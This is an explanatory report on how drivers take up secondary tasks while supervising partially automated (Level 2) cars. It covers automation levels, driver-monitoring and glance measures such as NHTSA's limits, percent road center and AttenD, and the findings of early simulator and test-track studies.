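# Secondary tasks among drivers who supervise partially automated cars

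## What a driver must do while the car steers itself

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises it. Carmakers sell this feature under names such as Volvo's Pilot Assist, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot. The driver must watch the road the whole time and take over whenever the system cannot handle a situation. While the car steers, drivers also answer messages, search for music on the dashboard screen, drink coffee and comb their hair, much as they do in ordinary cars. Traffic researchers want to know how much automation adds to this activity, and what happens when a driver who is busy with something else suddenly has to take over.

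### Cruise control, lane centering and the two together

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) controls the car's speed but does not steer. The driver chooses a speed and a following distance. When the car comes up behind slower traffic, the system reduces the throttle or applies the brakes to keep that distance, and it accelerates again once the lane ahead is clear.

Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane. Many cars also have lane keeping assistance, an older feature that briefly adjusts the steering only when the car is about to cross a line. A car is partially automated when ACC and lane centering are running at the same time.

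*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a field trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classes partial automation systems as aids to comfort and convenience. It distinguishes them from crash avoidance systems such as automatic emergency braking, which intervenes briefly when a collision is close. A car may have both, but a driver who watches it follow traffic smoothly for an hour learns very little about how it would behave in an emergency.

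### Level 2, and Level 3 as the contrast

*J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a vehicle-industry standard from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no sustained automation. ACC or lane centering alone is Level 1, and the two together are Level 2, called partial driving automation. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may look away until it alerts them to take over. Levels 4 and 5 do not depend on a driver to take over.

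The important step here is from Level 2 to Level 3. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "system drives". The public education campaign PAVE (2026) gives the Level 3 rule as "When the feature requests, you must drive", but a Level 2 driver cannot rely on such a request.

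A level describes the feature running at a given moment, so one car can switch between Levels 0, 1 and 2 several times on the way to work. It also describes the role the design gives the driver, whatever the driver does. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. Reading e-mail while a Level 2 system is running therefore does not make it a Level 3 system.

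Few people can buy a car with the more permissive kind of system, Level 3. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. It blames high cost, weak demand and slow regulation, and notes that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving. The more capable hands-free systems, which the trade calls "Level 2+", leave that responsibility with the driver.

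### What is left for the driver

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the driver's new job as "automation monitor". The car controls steering and speed, and the driver does everything else. Most importantly, the driver must watch for hazards and respond to them, because a Level 2 system can recognize only some of the objects and events it meets.

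The driver must also notice when the automation itself is failing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association in the United States, states that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". A failure without warning is called a silent failure. For example, above 65 mph, the ACC in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns that ACC is not a crash avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph limit, and a driver following moving traffic could go months without encountering it.

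On the Volvo S90 that Reagan and colleagues studied, the automatic steering in early software could also become inactive in curves, in tunnels and beside exits that had no lane lines. An icon on the instrument panel shows whether the steering is active, but it helps only if the driver looks at it.

A supervising driver must decide whether to step in, as well as react quickly. In an ordinary car, a driver who sees a stopped vehicle brakes, but a supervising driver has reason to expect the car to brake by itself and may wait a moment to see whether it does. The driver has little time to wait. The NTSB calculates that a car at 62 mph needs about 146 feet to stop under hard braking on dry, level road, and at that speed it covers 146 feet in 1.6 seconds.

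### Hands on the wheel, or only eyes on the road

Partial automation comes in a hands-on and a hands-free form. With a hands-on system the driver must keep at least one hand on the steering wheel. With a hands-free system the driver may take both hands off but must go on watching the road. The Mach-E has both, which makes the difference easy to see:

| | Hands-on BlueCruise | Hands-free BlueCruise |
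|---|---|---|
| Roads | Any type of road | Selected highways with entrance and exit ramps, mapped in detail |
| Check on the driver | Force on the steering wheel, and direction of gaze | Direction of gaze |
| Maximum cruise speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

The NTSB reports that in hands-on mode, a first visual warning appears after the driver has applied no force to the wheel for 15 seconds. In either mode, the system alerts a driver who looks away from the road for more than 5 continuous seconds. A car going 70 mph travels a little over 500 feet in 5 seconds.

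A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a hand on the wheel, but the driver may be reading a phone held in the other. A camera can track the driver's eyes and head, and hands-free systems depend on one because they leave both hands free for other tasks. Rules on hands-free driving differ between countries. S&P Global reports that a United Nations regulation now permits hands-free Level 2 driving on highways if the driver is constantly monitored, that mainland China prohibits it, and that the United States never formally banned it.

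### The basic terms

A secondary task is anything the driver does that is not part of driving or of supervising the automation, such as singing along to the radio. A visual-manual task is a secondary task that needs both the eyes and a hand, such as typing a message. A phone call over the car's loudspeakers is a secondary task but not a visual-manual one. Reagan and colleagues count phone handling, use of the center screen, reaching for objects and reading on paper as visual-manual tasks. They also count eating, drinking and grooming, although a practiced driver can eat a sandwich while hardly looking at it.

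A driver monitoring system estimates whether the driver is attentive. It may, for example, use a small camera on top of the steering column to track where the driver is looking, or a sensor to measure force on the steering wheel. If the driver seems inattentive, the system usually gives an attention reminder, which is a prompt to look at the road or hold the wheel. In the Volvo, the reminder was the text "Apply Steering". After a software update in 2018, the text came with a picture of two hands on a wheel that changed from amber to red, while the sound changed from repeating tones to pulsing ones.

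Overreliance means depending on the automation more than its abilities warrant and so watching it too little. A driver overrelies on it when he types a destination into the navigation screen at highway speed because the car has always braked for traffic before. The NTSB found overreliance in both fatal 2024 BlueCruise crashes it investigated.

### Why looking away comes to seem cheap

In a car with no automation, a driver who looks at a phone for long soon drifts toward the line or closes on the vehicle ahead, then looks up and corrects the error. Lane centering and ACC prevent most of these small errors, so a driver who looks down for four seconds will usually find the car still in the right position.

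Suppose a system needs the driver to step in once in every 10 hours of driving. The chance that this happens during a three-second glance away is about 1 in 12,000. If engineers improve the system until it needs help once in 1,000 hours, the chance falls to about 1 in 1.2 million. With either system, the driver can look away thousands of times without consequence, and each time adds to the evidence that looking away is safe. This conclusion is reasonable in that the system really has become more reliable. But a crash at 70 mph would be just as severe, and the driver has had less practice at stepping in.

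A better system can make the car safer even if the driver pays less attention. If a driver looks away for a tenth of the time in the first car and half of the time in the second, the driver would be looking away when a rescue is needed about once in 100 hours in the first and once in 2,000 hours in the second, so the improvement in the system outweighs the decline in attention. This calculation leaves out how long each glance away lasts, how quickly a driver who looks up can grasp what is wrong, and whether drivers save their glances for safer stretches of road. It also compares two automated cars, although the most important comparison for safety may be with a person who drives unaided and looks away less. Only measurements of real drivers can supply these quantities.

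There is evidence that drivers' attention declines. NTSB investigators found that drivers had disengaged from monitoring in several earlier crashes of Level 2 cars. But crashes are a selected sample, so they cannot show how the many drivers who never crash behave. Reagan and colleagues, who recorded ordinary trips, suggest that drivers may become more complacent as they grow comfortable with the technology.

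### How many cars can do this

The most detailed US figures come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the government. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) covers nine manufacturers, not including Tesla, with about 80 percent of the market. Of the 2023-model vehicles they built by the end of July 2023, 68 percent had ACC and 54 percent had lane centering, up from 5 percent and 1 percent in the 2015 model year.

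The share of 2023 cars that count as Level 2 is less certain. The NTSB reasons that a car with lane centering also has ACC, and concludes that more than half qualify. PARTS counted the combined system separately and found only 34 percent. It relied on manufacturers to say which vehicles met its definitions, and it notes that some models offer lane centering as a separate feature. The safest estimate is between one third and just over half. NHTSA's web page of the partnership's reports, *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, lists no later edition of these figures.

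Newer figures from China are higher. Level 2 cars made up 62.58 percent of new passenger vehicles from January to July 2025, according to industry ministry figures reported in People's Daily Online's *Shift in intelligent EVs enthuses consumers*. A year later, the share for 2026 so far had reached 70.5 percent, according to a ministry official quoted by the Xinhua reporter Tang (2026) in *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%*. The same official said the first Level 3 models had begun to drive in designated areas.

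The cars already on the road change far more slowly. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) estimates that 5 percent of registered US vehicles had ACC with lane centering in 2023. The institute now expects 24 percent by 2029, a projection that the National Safety Council reproduces. All of these figures count cars that have the equipment, even if their owners rarely use it. Still, supervising a car that steers itself is becoming an ordinary part of driving.

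### The open questions

How much more do drivers use phones and screens or eat when the car steers, and does lane centering add to the increase that ACC already causes? Do they put the phone down when traffic gets heavier or the road curves? When they need to intervene, how much later do they respond, and which hazards do they miss entirely? If drivers do pay less attention, the effect should appear in crash records, unless the automation compensates for it or the records are too poor to show it. Cameras and attention reminders may bring drivers' eyes back to the road, or drivers may only learn how to keep the reminders from going off. People who supervise AI agents face a similar task, and it is also unclear how far drivers' experience applies to them.

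## How glances and video are turned into measures of distraction

To answer each of those questions with a number, most researchers start from hours of video of drivers. They must decide when the driver began to use the phone, where the driver was looking at each moment, and which stretches of driving to count. The same driving can produce different findings depending on these decisions.

### Labeling video by hand

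A year of video from 50 drivers is more than a research team can watch, so researchers code only part of it. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, sampled short clips of ordinary driving from two Virginia Tech studies. In one, 50 people drove their own cars, and in the other, 120 people each borrowed a car for four weeks. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, coded all the interstate driving in the commutes of 30 Utah drivers, but only for two days of each week.

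In the Utah study, coders stepped through the video frame by frame and marked the start and end of each activity, using a written dictionary of what to count. The dictionary had five main distracting activities (text messaging, calling and dialing, radio listening, navigation and video). For each one, the coders noted whether the driver used hands and eyes or voice, and whether the device was a phone or the car's own system. Cooper and colleagues classed eating and drinking as fidgeting, which did not add to their count of secondary tasks, whereas Reagan and colleagues counted them as visual-manual tasks.

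Coders who expect automation to distract drivers may see more distraction when they know it is on. Cooper and colleagues guarded against this by sticking painter's tape over the part of the monitor that showed the automation's status. The coders labeled all the behavior first, then removed the tape and recorded when the automation was on.

To check whether coders apply the dictionary in the same way, researchers have two of them label the same video. The percentage of clips on which they agree is misleading when an activity is rare, because both coders will write "no phone" for most clips. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

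κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of clips on which the coders agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders label 100 clips and each finds a phone in 10 of them, but only 5 clips are on both lists. They agree on 90 clips, so A is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance is C = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Although the coders agree on 90 percent of the clips, half of the phone clips each one found are missing from the other's list.

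Cooper and colleagues had at least two people code 388 of the 670 videos. They accepted a kappa (agreement between coders, corrected for chance) of 0.6 on the detailed codes, and it rose above 0.9 once they merged those codes into whole tasks. The coders agreed more reliably on whether a driver was texting than on the details. A high kappa does not prove that the coders are right, since every coder will miss a phone held below the camera's view.

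### Eye trackers and machine vision

Eye trackers can automate much of the work of judging where the driver looks. Some are glasses that film the scene in front of the wearer and mark on the video where the wearer is looking. Others are cameras in the car that film the driver's face.

Recordings from eye-tracking glasses still need manual checking, because the dashboard moves in the picture whenever the driver's head turns. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026), software flagged likely glances at the car's screen, and the experimenters then reviewed every frame.

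A camera fixed in the car can automatically assign gaze to zones such as the windshield or the center screen. Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, used the production camera behind the steering wheel of Mercedes-Benz test cars, alongside logs of touchscreen use. The camera detected more than 90 percent of looks at the center screen (its true positive rate).

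Researchers have to clean the raw signal before they can count glances. If the driver blinks in the middle of a 2.4-second glance at the screen, the tracker may record two glances of about 1.1 seconds instead of one long one. Ebel and colleagues therefore filled in eyelid closures shorter than 500 milliseconds and tracking losses shorter than 300 milliseconds. They also smoothed over glances shorter than 120 milliseconds, the shortest fixation a person can control. The study with the glasses used a minimum of 100 milliseconds.

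Engel and Flohr (2026), in *From Laboratory to Road*, tested eye-tracking glasses by having a driver stare at the license plates of other vehicles and say which one he was looking at. Across 41 scenes, the glasses were off by an average of 4.58 degrees. Most of this error was a constant offset caused by how the glasses sat on his face, and correcting for it reduced the error to 1.10 degrees. The test included only one driver, so it does not show how common such large errors are.

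Cameras pointed at the face track gaze most accurately when the driver looks roughly straight ahead. In *LISA* (2026), errors stayed low within about 40 degrees to either side and within a vertical band of 20 degrees. A phone in the driver's lap probably falls outside that band. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) describes a model that estimates which point of the road scene a driver is looking at. For drivers who were not in the training data, its estimates were off by 96 pixels on average, with larger errors toward the edges of the scene. Errors above 200 pixels often came from blur, poor light or reflections that hid the iris. These systems therefore detect glances at the road more reliably than they identify what else a driver is looking at.

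Recognizing the task itself is harder. Older classifiers choose from a fixed list of activities, such as "drinking" or "texting with the right hand", and cannot name any others. Vision-language models, which describe a video in ordinary words, could remove this limit. *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* (Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them and found that none could reliably describe fine details, such as whether a driver was opening or closing a bottle. Training on detailed descriptions of driver behavior raised the score from 66 to 76, as graded by another language model. *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* (Sakajo, Takato and colleagues, 2025) used paired videos of the road and the driver, and also found that training helped considerably but the models still missed subtle events. Lerch and colleagues tested open models from 2025 or earlier,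 and newer ones may do better. Studies that need to distinguish reading a message from typing one still need human coders.

### The standard glance measures

Suppose a recording lasts T seconds and contains n off-road glances, whose start and end times give their lengths, d₁, d₂, …, dₙ.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of time with eyes off the road | (d₁ + … + dₙ) / T |
| Mean off-road glance | (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n |
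| Longest off-road glance | The largest of d₁, …, dₙ |
| Share of glances over 2 seconds | Number of glances longer than 2 s, divided by n |
| Total off-road time per task | d₁ + … + dₙ, counted from the start of the task to its end |
| Percent road center | 100 × gaze points inside a central circle / all gaze points |

Researchers single out 2 seconds because longer glances away from the road go with a higher risk of crashing. The figure also appears in the voluntary guidelines for built-in screens and other devices that NHTSA (2013) issued to carmakers. In NHTSA's test, 24 people drive a simulator behind another car at 50 mph on a straight road and perform a task once, for example entering an address. The carmaker should block the task while the car is moving unless at least 21 of the 24 people meet each of these limits:

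- No more than 15 percent of their off-road glances, rounded up, last longer than 2.0 seconds.
- Their mean off-road glance is no longer than 2.0 seconds.
- Their off-road glances add up to no more than 12.0 seconds.

The U.S. Department of Transportation describes a study of phone use in which text messaging took drivers' eyes off the road for an average total of 23.3 seconds. That is almost twice the limit in the guidelines, though they do not cover handheld phones.

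NHTSA meant the 12-second limit on total eyes-off-road time to match the distraction of tuning a car radio by hand, which it took as acceptable. Young criticizes the limit in *Need for Revised Total Eyes-Off-Road Criterion in the NHTSA Distraction Guidelines*. In the test-track data behind it, four of the nine radio-tuning tasks failed the limit, and on the worst radio, 8 of 20 people needed more than 12 seconds. Young also points to research on real crashes in which the length of single glances predicted risk better than the total did, especially when the car ahead braked during a long glance. This is a good reason to give the total less weight than the longest glances. Neither NHTSA's test nor the radio data involved a car that steers itself, so it is unclear whether the same limits suit a supervising driver.

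The guidelines also count every glance away from the road ahead, including glances at mirrors. An older guideline from carmakers counted only glances at the device and allowed 20 seconds. All nine radio tasks passed it. Comparing "total glance time" across studies requires knowing which rule the researchers used.

Percent road center instead measures how much of the driver's gaze falls near the center of the road. Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, in *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, used a circle with a radius of 8 degrees around the driver's most frequent gaze direction. Attentive drivers scored about 70 percent. An earlier detection method by Victor used a 10-degree circle and treated a score below 58 percent over one minute as a sign of visual distraction. Because the circle is centered on the driver's own habitual gaze, a constant offset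 like the one in Engel and Flohr's glasses shifts the gaze points and the circle together and does not change the score. The same offset could easily make a zone-based system record a glance at the speedometer as a glance at the road.

### AttenD: a buffer that drains and refills

A driver who looks away six times in quick succession may never make a long glance and still have little idea of what the traffic is doing. The AttenD algorithm, which Kircher and colleagues tested in an instrumented Saab with seven drivers, keeps a running account of such behavior. It works as follows:

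1. The driver starts with a full buffer of 2 seconds.
2. While the driver looks away from the part of the windows that matters for driving, the buffer drains by one second per second.
3. If the driver looks at a mirror or the speedometer, the buffer starts to drain only after 1 second, because driving requires such glances.
4. When the driver looks back at the road, the buffer waits 0.1 seconds and then refills, up to the maximum of 2 seconds. The wait allows for the time the eyes and mind need to readjust.
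5. When the buffer reaches zero, the algorithm classifies the driver as distracted. It gives a warning if the car is also going faster than 50 km/h and the driver is not signaling, braking or steering sharply.

The fixed rules do not suit every road. A good driver looks to the side and checks the mirrors more often beside an on-ramp. In *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm*, Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher give each area its own buffer, with requirements that change with the situation. A driver who stares at the road ahead and neglects the mirrors can then count as inattentive. They tried this version with 16 bus drivers in a simulator, to check that the drivers were attentive before taking back control from an automated bus.

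### Twenty seconds with two drivers

An invented example shows how the measures work. Driver A is choosing a song on the center screen. She watches the road for 4.0 seconds, then looks at the screen five times for 1.2 seconds each, with 0.6 seconds on the road between looks. She then watches the road for the remaining 7.6 seconds.

Her off-road glances add up to 6.0 seconds, which is 30 percent of the 20 seconds. The mean and the longest glance are both 1.2 seconds, so no glance is longer than 2 seconds. If she spends 1.0 second of the remaining 14.0 seconds of on-road glances looking at a sign outside the central circle, her gaze is inside the circle for 13.0 seconds, and percent road center is 65.

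For AttenD, the buffer is assumed to refill as fast as it drains. Her first look at the screen takes it from 2.0 seconds to 0.8. Looking back at the road for 0.6 seconds adds 0.5, because the first 0.1 seconds do not count, so the buffer is at 1.3 when she starts the second look and 0.1 when she ends it. It is at 0.6 when she starts the third look and runs out halfway through. It runs out again during the fourth and fifth looks.

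Driver B also chooses a song. He watches the road for 6.0 seconds, looks at the screen for 3.4 seconds, watches the road for 5.0 seconds, looks at the screen again for 1.0 second, and watches the road for the last 4.6 seconds. His time watching the road includes 4.6 seconds watching a truck merge from the right, outside the central circle.

| Measure | Driver A | Driver B | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
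| Share of time with eyes off the road | 30% | 22% | A |
| Total off-road time for the task | 6.0 s | 4.4 s | A |
| Times the AttenD buffer empties | 3 | 1 | A |
| Mean off-road glance | 1.2 s | 2.2 s | B |
| Longest off-road glance | 1.2 s | 3.4 s | B |
| Share of glances over 2 seconds | 0% | 50% | B |
| Percent road center | 65% | 55% | B |

Driver A stays within all three of NHTSA's limits, although AttenD classifies her as distracted three times. Driver B exceeds the limit on mean glance duration but meets the one on the number of long glances, because 15 percent of two glances rounds up to one, so one long glance is allowed. A timer that restarts whenever the driver looks at the road, like the one in Ford's BlueCruise, would never warn Driver A if she kept glancing this way.

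If the car ahead brakes suddenly, Driver B is probably in more danger, because at 70 mph he travels about 350 feet during his long glance, while Driver A never goes more than about 125 feet without looking up. But 0.6 seconds may be too short for Driver A to notice that the car is slowly drifting or that the steering icon has gone out. Driver B's low score on percent road center is not a fault, since a driver should watch a merging truck.

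### Why studies disagree

Some disagreements arise because researchers measure different things. The share of time that drivers spend on secondary tasks is the number of tasks multiplied by their average length, divided by total driving time. A driver who performs 6 tasks an hour in manual driving, each lasting 30 seconds, spends 5 percent of the time on them. If she performs 9 tasks an hour with automation, each lasting 20 seconds, the share is still 5 percent. One team could correctly report a 50 percent increase in the number of tasks, and another could correctly report no change in the share of time. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, avoid this confusion by analyzing frequency, duration and share of time separately.

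The share of clips that contain a task also depends on clip length. If a driver does a 10-second task once every 100 seconds, a random 5-second clip will include some part of the task 15 percent of the time, and a random 20-second clip will include some part of it 30 percent of the time. The driver is busy with the task for 10 percent of the time in both cases, so this measure is comparable only between studies with clips of equal length.

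Readers also often mistake odds ratios for ratios of shares. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Ebel and colleagues found that the odds of a touchscreen glance longer than 2 seconds were 3.6 times as high with ACC and lane centering as in manual driving. If such a glance occurred in 10 percent of manual touchscreen sequences, an odds ratio of 3.6 would raise the share to about 29 percent, or 2.9 times as high. If it occurred in 40 percent, the share would rise to about 71 percent, only 1.8 times as high. The mean glance duration in the same data grew by just 20 percent, because long glances can become much more common without changing the average much.

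The most serious problem is finding manual driving that makes a fair comparison, because drivers choose when to use automation. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, an analysis of 47 vehicles, found that drivers used it mostly on motorways, for an average of 7.2 minutes in trips of 22.8 minutes. The Utah drivers also used it less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder. Suppose drivers spend 20 percent of their time on the phone on motorways and 10 percent in town, whether or not automation is on. If their manual driving is split equally between the two, they spend 15 percent of it on the phone. If they use automation only on motorways, it would appear to raise phone use by a third even though it had no effect.

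Speed can bias the comparison in the other direction. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025), which draws on data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, reports that glances into the car get shorter as speed rises and longer when lane centering is on. If drivers use automation mainly at high speed, comparing automated driving with manual driving at all speeds would understate how much longer glances get with automation on.

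Researchers can reduce these biases by matching clips. In one of two data sets, Dunn and colleagues paired each clip of a driver using automation with a clip of the same driver when it was available but off, on the same day of the week and at a similar time and speed. In this matched set, errors of judgment, which were mostly speeding, appeared in 11 percent of clips with automation on and 17.5 percent with it off. In the other set, which was not matched, speeding was more common with automation on. The sampling may explain part of this reversal, but the drivers also differed, since one group owned their cars and the other borrowed them.

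Matching cannot control for a driver's reasons for switching the system on. A driver may turn it on because he is tired or because he wants to answer a message. Cooper and colleagues dealt with this by telling drivers not to use automation on one randomly chosen day each week. Drivers showed more signs of fatigue and fidgeted more when using automation than when they chose to drive manually. Both differences disappeared when automated driving was compared with the assigned manual days.

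The assigned days are the better comparison because the drivers did not choose them. The comparison is still imperfect because those days include heavy traffic, in which the drivers would have switched the system off anyway. But heavy traffic should make drivers look less sleepy, so including it would tend to exaggerate any fatigue from automation. This makes the finding that automation did not add to fatigue more convincing, although a study of 30 people could miss a small effect.

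### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about an argument at work. Researchers call this cognitive distraction, and every measure based on off-road glances counts it as perfect attention. Percent road center may even rise, because people doing a listening or speaking task tend to fix their gaze on the middle of the road. Victor's method therefore treated a score above 92 percent as a warning sign. In one simulator study, however, drivers with no extra task also scored above 90 percent, so a high score is hard to trust as a sign of distraction.

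Some researchers look for subtler signs of distraction. *Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* (2022) proposes tracking how the pattern of glances at the dashboard changes over time, and tests the idea in manual driving. Uccello et al. (2026), in *Driver Visual-Cognitive Distraction Monitoring*, combine eye tracking with measurements from the vehicle. Both approaches may be less useful in a partially automated car, because the driver has less reason to check the speedometer when the car holds its own speed, and the steering data mostly reflect the automation.

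Detectors of cognitive distraction are hard to test because nobody has a dependable record of what drivers were thinking. *EyeCue* (2026) describes a system that infers cognitive distraction from gaze and the road scene together. To label videos that had no expert labels, its developers cut them into 16-frame clips, selected those in which gaze departed from the video's average pattern, and asked experts to judge them. Experts would never see clips of drivers who daydream while their eyes move normally, so a system trained on these labels has little chance of learning to recognize such drivers.

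## Early simulator and test-track experiments in which drivers chose their own tasks

Most experiments on distracted driving assign drivers a task and measure how well they cope. These experiments cannot show how often drivers would take up the task unprompted. To find out, researchers put people in cars that steered themselves, left something to do within reach, and observed how often they did it.

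*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, a review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), describes a 1996 simulator study in which Levitan and Bloomfield gave 36 people access to a laptop while the car drove itself. The participants turned to it about 15 times per drive. In 2005, Omae and colleagues let 30 people ride in an automated car on a test track, after warning them that the steering could fail and that they would have to correct it. Eight fell asleep. Others read, used their phones or leaned out of the window, and said afterwards that they were bored and had nothing to do.

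Researchers of this period often called the combination of ACC and automatic steering "highly automated driving". The equipment did what a Level 2 system does today, but some experimenters stressed to drivers that the system could fail, while others promised that it would not.

### The Leeds simulator

In *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012) tested 49 high-mileage drivers in the University of Leeds driving simulator, a Jaguar cab inside a projection dome. The dome tilts and slides on rails so that the driver feels the car brake and turn. Each driver covered the same 55 miles of simulated motorway three times, and each drive took about 45 minutes. Everyone drove manually first. On the second drive, 25 of them had adaptive cruise control and steered for themselves, while the other 24 had automatic steering and controlled their own speed.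 On the third drive, everyone had both systems.

Drivers could eat a snack, read a magazine, do a crossword, put on makeup, listen to the radio, play air guitar or watch a DVD on a screen in the center console. The experimenters told them that the automation was 100 percent reliable, but also told them to take the same care as on a real road. Only the radio and the DVD occupied drivers for a large part of the journey. The DVD matters more because drivers have to look away from the road to watch it. The table gives the average share of each drive during which the DVD was running.

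| | Manual | One system | ACC and automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that had ACC first | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Group that had automatic steering first | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

Twenty-four of the 49 drivers never turned the DVD on in any drive, so given these averages, the other 25 must have had it running for about 65 percent of the third drive. Eating also became more common. The group that had ACC first ate 9 times in the manual drive, 17 times with ACC and 14 times with both systems. In the other group, the count rose from 3 to 22 to 33.

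Drivers were not necessarily watching the DVD whenever it was running, but the eye tracker showed that in both groups they looked less at the center of the road with each step up in automation. Drivers who never used the DVD also looked there less, so the DVD explains only part of the change.

Carsten and colleagues expected ACC and automatic steering to have similar effects, since most analyses of driving treat speed control and steering as equivalent. They suggest that the two differ in how far ahead the driver must look. A driver who is steering has to read the road ahead, and a small error in heading can take the car out of its lane within seconds. A driver who controls only the speed can check that nothing is close ahead and then look away for a while. The simulated traffic made this especially easy because there was usually no car directly in front. On a crowded road, automatic steering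 alone would let the driver look away much less.

The fixed order of the drives weakens the comparison. By the third drive, people had spent an hour and a half on the same motorway and may have started a film out of boredom. Boredom cannot explain the gap in the second drive, when both groups had been driving equally long but one ran the DVD 18 percent of the time and the other 4 percent. But that gap reflects only a few people's choices, and if the two systems had the same effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 11. The result makes it plausible that steering matters more than speed control, but does not prove it.

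### Heavier traffic

Jamson, Merat and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions*, used the same simulator to test whether drivers adjust their behaviour to the traffic. Their 49 drivers each completed one manual drive and one in which ACC and automatic steering were available, in an order that varied between drivers. Each drive had a section of light traffic (500 vehicles per lane per hour) and a section of heavy traffic (1,500).

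Drivers played the DVD 32.5 percent of the time with automation and 2.6 percent of the time in manual driving. Radio use rose much less, from 41.1 to 54.1 percent. Percent road center fell from 74.5 to 54.0. Jamson and colleagues defined the road center as a circle of only 6 degrees, so these scores are not directly comparable with the thresholds given earlier.

When people drove manually, they watched the road equally closely in light and heavy traffic. With the automation on, they watched it more in heavy traffic than in light, though still less than when they drove themselves. This is modest early evidence of self-regulation. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and Jamson and colleagues did not report DVD use separately for the two traffic levels. Drivers may have paused the film in heavy traffic, or left it running and glanced up more often.

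Automation also changed how people drove. To overtake, drivers had to switch the system off, change lanes by hand and switch it on again, and many chose not to. The share of time drivers spent in the fastest lane fell from 32.3 to 13.3 percent, even though this made the journey longer. In light traffic they spent less time closing in on the car ahead, because the system kept its distance better than they did. They were also drowsier, with their eyes at least three-quarters closed for 3.8 percent of the time with automation and 1.8 percent without it.

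The two Leeds papers may not be independent evidence. Each reports on 49 drivers, and averaging the two groups in the earlier paper gives DVD use of 2.6 percent in manual driving and 33 percent with both systems, almost exactly what Jamson and colleagues found. In their review, de Winter and colleagues attribute the 32.5 percent figure to Carsten. However, the papers give different average ages for the drivers (about 48 in the first and 37 in the second) and a different order of drives. It is safer to count the Leeds result once.

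### A real car on a test track

*Human Factors Issues Associated with Limited Ability Autonomous Driving Systems* (Llaneras, Salinger and Green, 2013) compared ACC alone with ACC plus lane centering in a real car. This comparison isolates the effect of automatic steering. The system was reliable and did not check whether the driver was paying attention. General Motors and the US Federal Highway Administration sponsored the study.

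Of 12 drivers with both systems, 10 reached into the back of the car, 8 ate, and 6 sent text messages or e-mail. With ACC alone, only 1 or 2 of 12 did each of these things. In both conditions, 11 of 12 listened to music, as expected for a task that does not require vision.

The drives with both systems lasted an hour and a half to two hours, about twice as long as those with ACC, so drivers had more time to get hungry or receive a message. That can account for only part of the difference. If 2 of 12 drivers ate during the first hour, and the others were just as likely to eat during the second, about 4 of the 12 would have eaten after two hours, half as many as in the study. This calculation leaves out boredom, which would make drivers more likely to eat in the second hour than in the first.

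Drivers also spent 33 percent more time looking away from the road than with ACC alone, and their excessively long off-road glances lasted 27 percent longer. Thomas Dingus, director of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, reports these results in a slide presentation, *Human Factors Studies of Next-generation Vehicular Technology*. The researchers measured looking away by how far drivers turned their heads, so they would not have counted a driver who lowered only his eyes to a phone. Drivers therefore probably looked away more than the researchers measured in both conditions.

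### Pooled results

Twelve of the studies that de Winter and colleagues reviewed counted how many tasks drivers completed on a screen in the car. Drivers completed 12 percent more tasks with ACC than when driving manually, and 161 percent more when the car also steered. Across 32 studies, drivers rated their own workload on a scale from 0 to 100 at an average of 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with ACC and 22.7 when the car also steered.

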